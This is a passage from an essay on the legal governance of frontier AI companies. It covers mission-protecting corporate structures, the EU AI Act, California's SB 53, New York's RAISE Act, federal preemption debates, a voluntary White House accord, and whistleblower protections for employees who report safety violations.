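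McDonnell and Rozenshtein would use the law to help constrained firms compete. They think structures such as OpenAI's nonprofit and Anthropic's trust are more promising than an ordinary benefit corporation because these structures change who holds power. But they accept that such firms are at a disadvantage against less constrained rivals, which can offer engineers higher pay and more exciting work.

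They therefore suggest that governments give firms with approved structures lighter regulation, preference in public contracts, or access to publicly held intellectual property. In the example, the constrained firm's thirty researchers produce $60 million a year less than they would at its rival, so an advantage worth that much would close the gap. Matching the rival's pay for all 100 researchers would cost $200 million. At the extreme, a regulator could require every developer to hold a federal charter and revoke the charters of unsafe developers.

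Arbel (2026), in *Catalytic Regulation*, makes a broader case for rewarding safety. In 1956 Ford offered seat belts for an extra $9 and gained no competitive edge from its safety campaign. Three years later Volvo made its three-point belt, a much better design, available to other manufacturers. One company's generosity can help all its rivals' customers, but Ford's experience suggests why few companies will expect to profit from safety. Board Agenda, a magazine for company directors, reports that Tallarita hopes for an alliance between AI safety and the profit motive. Subsidies are one way to create that alliance where customers will not pay for safety.

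All this assumes that officials can tell an effective governance structure from one that is only for show. They would have to decide, for instance, how much credit Anthropic's trust deserves when the founders' influence over a nominating committee can affect who gets the deciding seat on the board. If they were too generous, they would relax the rules for firms that had not earned it. McDonnell and Rozenshtein themselves warn that unusual governance might lull regulators into "a false sense of security".

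One proposal is that regulators might appoint one or a few directors or observers, but not a majority of the board. An appointed director would see internal information early and could tell the regulator which questions to ask. The attorneys general's conditions on OpenAI's restructuring are a modest step in this direction, since they give a public official advance notice of changes to the company's governance.

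Other writers give company law a larger role. Ferreras (2025), in *Ethical and Safe AI Development*, calls corporate governance "the missing piece" and considers the usual debate about too much or too little regulation irrelevant. Gadinis (2026), in *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law*, argues that corporate law already regulates AI, noting that Musk and Altman fought over OpenAI's future in court rather than in Congress. That lawsuit is weak evidence for the claim because it ended without a ruling on OpenAI's mission. The attorneys general's intervention is better evidence, though they are public officials and could act only because OpenAI had a charity at the top of its corporate structure.

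### The laws in December 2026

State legislators introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, according to *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026). The subjects range from deepfakes to biased decisions and rogue systems. The European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are among the laws that apply to developers of the most capable models.

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, comes closest to setting a safety standard. It binds any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. It imposes the heaviest duties on developers of models that could cause large-scale harm, which it presumes to include any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. These developers must test their models, assess and reduce the risks, secure the models and report serious incidents. But the act does not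 set an acceptable level of risk, and its code of practice leaves companies to define their own. The European Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw it.

SB 53, signed in September 2025, mainly requires large developers to publish their own rules and follow them. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and normally have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state. The law sets no standard for how safe a model must be. A developer may also weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A promise like Anthropic's original commitment to pause would therefore be almost as easy to drop under SB 53 as without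 it.

New York's RAISE Act follows California's approach but shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours and creates an oversight office within the state's financial regulator. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The last column of the table compares the largest penalties with Anthropic's revenue, which was running at about $69 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026.

| Measure | What it requires | Who checks | Largest penalty | Equivalent in Anthropic's revenue |
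|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce serious risks | European Commission | 3% of worldwide annual revenue, or €15 million if higher | 11 days |
| SB 53 | Publish and follow the developer's own framework | State attorney general | $1 million per violation | 8 minutes |
| RAISE Act | Publish and follow the developer's own framework | State oversight office and attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 8 minutes, then 23 minutes |
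| White House accord | Internal controls, an outside audit and board oversight | An auditor the developer works with | None | None |

The European fine would be about $2.1 billion at that rate, but the actual figure would be lower because the act uses the previous year's revenue and the company is growing fast. Suppose Anthropic could avoid a three-month delay costing it $3.4 billion by ignoring one of these laws. A $2.1 billion European fine would take back about three-fifths of that gain, and California would need to prove about 3,400 separate violations to take back all of it. A company that considered only the money would pay either fine, but the Commission could also remove the gain by ordering the model off the market.

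The American penalties may still influence companies that care about their reputation or want to avoid a public lawsuit. Publication also lets journalists, employees and investors compare a developer's conduct with its written framework. But laws of this kind do little to put the competitors in the example on equal terms, because a developer with a weak framework can comply fully and keep producing $10 million for each researcher.

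### Federal law and the White House accord

*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law by early December 2026. The administration had tried to override state AI laws by other means. An executive order of December 2025 set up a task force to challenge those laws in court and withheld some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. The White House published a legislative framework in March, and in July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a policy statement claiming that federal rules displace some state laws. None of these is a statute, and EPIC argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to cancel a state's law.

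The leading bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations and deals with risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. As introduced, it would have barred states from adding their own duties in those areas. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes an earlier draft by the same pair that would have overridden state laws for three years. In a joint letter, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states opposed such a freeze.

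In November Trahan proposed making the bill a minimum standard, which would override weaker state laws but leave stricter ones in force. Lau and colleagues report that the new version would also require disclosures and audits when a developer uses AI to build better AI with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might proceed without him when the new Congress meets in January.

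Whether federal rules set a floor or a ceiling for state rules matters to the argument about competition. A weak federal ceiling would bind every American developer equally but could leave them all free to do the risky work. Under a federal floor, a state could still set stricter rules, and a developer would have to comply with them to sell there.

Industry replies that complying with fifty sets of rules is expensive, especially for small firms. CCIA's chief economist estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Most of that is extra tax revenue he attributes to faster AI adoption, based on the association's own assumptions. The concern about small firms applies less to the FRONTIER Act, because few of them train models above its threshold.

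The White House Accord on Super Intelligence goes further than SB 53 in calling for an outside audit. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. President Trump signed it on 29 September with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists its four layers: controls on models during training and use, an internal team to check those controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives their reports.

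On paper, this gives a form of mission guardian to companies such as Meta and xAI that had nothing comparable to Anthropic's trust. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord names no common auditor and no single method of testing, so one company can accept a much easier audit than another. The accord doesn't require a signatory to delay a product after a bad report, and a company that withdrew would risk embarrassment and the president's displeasure but no fine. According to the text, "it may make sense to codify these steps" in law later. Until then, the accord has the same limits as the private arrangements it is built from, because its success depends on the directors who sit on those committees.

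### Employees who report

Even a strict law with large fines fails if nobody outside the company learns of the violation. In the example, when the chance of detection was one in ten, the penalty had to exceed $1.4 billion to deter the firm from cheating. If employees are willing to report cheating, and this raises the chance to one in two, a penalty of just over $280 million is enough. With a fine of $1 million, the firm would cheat even if it were certain to be caught.

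Public enforcement therefore needs some of the same public-spirited employees as private governance, but they don't have to risk or do as much. Suppose a researcher earns $8 million a year and would give up at most $3 million for safety. If she has a 50% chance of losing a year's pay for reporting her employer, her expected loss is $4 million, and she stays silent. If the law gave her a 50% chance of recovering that pay in court, her expected loss would fall to $2 million, and she would report. She also wouldn't have to persuade her colleagues to threaten a walkout or win a board vote.

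A whistleblower also needs a rule that her employer has broken. Current and former OpenAI and DeepMind staff explained in a 2024 open letter that ordinary whistleblower protection covers illegal conduct, whereas many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. A company's own safety policy does not solve this, because breaking it may be legal. SB 53 helps by making a large developer's published framework enforceable while that framework remains in place.

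SB 53 also bars developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, and from using contracts to silence them. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports. If an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

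But the protection covers only employees whose work includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, and it covers only their reports to public authorities or to people inside the company with power over the employee or the problem. An engineer on a product team who found a concealed test result might have to rely on more general employment law. So might researchers who warned colleagues about a risky model design, as the three OpenAI dismissed in 2026 had done, unless those colleagues had the authority to investigate. The Utah bill would have given whistleblowers a right to sue. Fiefia said at the panel Keith covered that he will bring the bill back in the coming session.

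Private governance can make such laws work better. A trust or an independent safety committee gives an employee someone to approach before she goes to the state, and its members may understand a technical warning that an overworked attorney general's office would miss. The law gives the committee a reason not to bury her report, since she can take the same evidence to a prosecutor. But the prosecutor will hear of the danger only if staff understand it and are willing to speak.

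Private arrangements replace public rules when a government gives up some of its rules in exchange for them. Ball's scheme would protect certified developers from lawsuits over misuse, and McDonnell and Rozenshtein would relax some rules for firms with approved structures. Either exchange could be worthwhile if the private body is strict, but the public loses protection if it is not. Whistleblower protection involves no such exchange, because a company with an excellent board loses nothing when its employees can also report concerns to the state.

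Such protection would matter most at the less constrained firm, where the Zurich experiments suggest that many scrupulous people would still take jobs.
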